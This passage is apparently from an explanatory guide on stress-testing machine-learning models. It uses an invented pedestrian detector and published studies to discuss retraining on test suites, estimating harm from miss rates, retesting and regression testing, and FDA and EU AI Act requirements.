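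Retraining can also close the gap on a stress test without fixing the weakness the test exposed. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network after adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary data. When they tested it with "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%, because it had only learned to ignore the original phrase.

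An unchanged score needs caution too, since a model that learns nothing from a few hundred examples might still learn from many thousands.

For the invented detector, the company could photograph 100 more wheelchair users elsewhere, along with empty streets so that the detector does not learn to always answer "pedestrian". Suppose the company used these photos to train the version that missed only 12 of the 60 wheelchair users, and that held-out accuracy stayed at 98%. A lack of training examples was then probably a large part of the problem. But the new version still missed more wheelchair users than walkers, so the company should also test for a shortcut.

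### Estimating the harm

Now that the company has measured the miss rate p, it can complete the calculation it used to rank concepts. If its customers' cars meet N pedestrians a day, a share e of them fit the concept, and a share h of misses lead to a collision, the expected number of collisions a day is N · e · p · h.

Suppose the company's customers drive 1,000 cars that each meet 200 pedestrians a day, so N = 200,000. The driver or the radar usually prevents an accident, so only one miss in 10,000 leads to a collision.

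| | Wheelchair users | People under umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians (e) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Encounters a day | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Miss rate (p) | 20% | 5% |
| Misses a day | 200 | 300 |
| Collisions a year | 7 | 11 |

Missed pedestrians with umbrellas account for more collisions in total, so a company that only wanted to minimise collisions would work on them first. But the detector is four times as likely to miss a given wheelchair user as a given person with an umbrella, and the wheelchair user cannot choose to avoid the risk. The company cannot judge whether that is acceptable from the collision total alone.

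These figures are rough. With 12 misses in 60 images, the true miss rate could be from 12% to 32%, which would mean 4 to 12 collisions a year. The rate on the road may also differ from the rate in staged photographs.

### Choosing a response

Collecting data and retraining makes the most sense when inoculation has closed the gap, because retraining then removes the cause of the failure. The new data must add information, since resampling the existing deaths hardly helped in the hospital study. To remove a shortcut, the company needs cases that break the link between people and crossings, such as people far from any crossing and crossings with nobody on them. Retraining takes time and can make the model worse at something else. If the model itself is causing the failure, the money is better spent on a different model or an additional sensor.

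Restricting use takes effect at once. It suits conditions that customers can recognise and avoid, such as night driving, but the company cannot tell its customers to avoid streets with wheelchair users.

Handing cases to a person works if the system can identify the difficult cases and the person has time to deal with them. A hospital could use a drain detector to send every X-ray without a chest drain to a radiologist. The pedestrian detector cannot alert a driver to someone it has not detected, and the driver may have only a second or two to react.

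Accepting the risk is reasonable when the harm is small or the alternatives would do more harm. Withdrawing an emergency braking system because it misses some wheelchair users could leave everyone less safe, including the wheelchair users it does detect. Yang and colleagues describe a fictional developer who accepts a new chatbot model that handles numbers better but does slightly worse on a test of what pronouns refer to. Whoever accepts such a risk should record the failure rate and the reasons, and tell customers about the weakness.

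The invented company has good reason to collect more wheelchair photographs before it releases the detector, because the first 100 helped so much.

### Training on the test suite

If the company adds its 60 test photographs to the training data, a better score on them could mean only that the detector has learned those images. Training on half of the photographs and testing on the other half is not much safer, because both halves share the same camera, volunteers and wheelchairs.

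Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, measured how well such training generalizes. They trained BERT models on part of HateCheck, whose functionalities fall into 11 classes, such as negation and slurs. In separate runs, they left out one functionality, one target group or one whole class, then tested the models on what they had left out.

Accuracy rose sharply on new cases of the functionalities used in training. It also rose on the omitted functionalities, and rose more on the omitted groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group. It fell slightly on the omitted classes, by an amount that chance could explain. The models got significantly worse on ordinary tweets. One harmless tweet was a request for a scholarship, written with spaces between the letters. A model put the probability that it was harmless at 98.5% before the training and 1.4%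 afterwards. HateCheck uses the same spacing to disguise hate, so the model had probably learned to treat spaced letters as a sign of hate.

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), a larger study, used the CheckList suites for three tasks. When the researchers trained a reading comprehension model first on ordinary data and then only on the suite, the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. The model still passed nearly all the suite's tests. Many were invariance tests, which it could pass by always giving a useless answer, such as the first word of the passage.

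Mixing ordinary data into the second stage prevented this collapse. The table shows the results with this mixed data. Each score is the harmonic mean of the suite's average pass rate and the score on ordinary data, so a model must do well on both to score highly.

| | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the suite | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Trained on the suite, tested on the same functionalities | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
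| Tested on an omitted functionality | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Tested on an omitted class | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

For reading comprehension, scores rose 22 points on the functionalities used in training but less than one point on those left out, so a developer who tested only the former would not see how little the gain carried over. The sentiment models improved more widely, but part of that gain may come from learning to give the neutral answers that the suite counts as correct.

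Training on only one side of a contrast can do harm. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. Models trained on only one kind of question tended to get the other wrong. Similarly, a detector trained on wheelchair users but never on empty wheelchairs may learn to brake for any wheelchair.

Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods available at the time. Larger models may generalise better than BERT, but a developer can only find out by holding some tests out of training and evaluating the model on them. The same check works for language models that receive rules in their prompt. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) removes the rule that applies to a test case and measures whether the remaining rules still help.

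### Retesting after a change

Fresh cases give the clearest evidence that a repair worked, because a suite, like any test set, is no longer an independent check once the model has been adjusted until it passes. The company should photograph new volunteers at new spots, or set aside several batches at the start and use a new one for each round.

The company can also keep a related concept out of training. If it adds only images of wheelchair users and the detector also gets better at finding people with walking frames, the improvement extends beyond wheelchair users. If the detector doesn't improve on walking frames, they need their own training data and test suite.

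Old suites are still useful for regression testing, in which developers rerun them on each new version to check that what worked before still works. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of concepts for these tests and reviewing new data for more to add. Although passing a familiar suite is weak evidence, a sudden drop in performance still deserves attention.

### What a pass permits one to say

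If a later version misses 4 of 200 wheelchair users in new photographs, and the company set a 5% limit beforehand, it can say with 95% confidence that this version's miss rate is below 5% for wheelchair users who are at least half visible, in daylight, at randomly chosen spots in this city. The statement does not cover dusk, wheelchair users behind parked cars or the next version of the detector. The company also cannot say that the detector "understands" wheelchairs, since it may have found the people by some cue that all 200 images share.

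### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published draft guidance for medical devices that use AI. In the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency recommends that manufacturers:

- keep test data away from the development process and generally take them from different sites, for example at least three in different parts of the US
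- report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment, as well as overall
- set the criteria for success in advance and account for multiple tests
- explain any difference between the tested version and the released one
- monitor performance after release

A manufacturer that claims a certain performance for a subgroup should test enough patients to support the claim statistically. Without such a claim, a reasonable number of patients is enough. The guidance's list of subgroups does not mention chest drains, so a manufacturer would have to include them under the catch-all for other relevant factors.

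The guidance is not binding. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has already finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device after approval, such as retraining, and how it will test them (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

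In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation and monitoring. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, but it sets no general limit on failure rates. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Pinsent Masons, another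 law firm, says the delay should give policymakers time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses need to comply.
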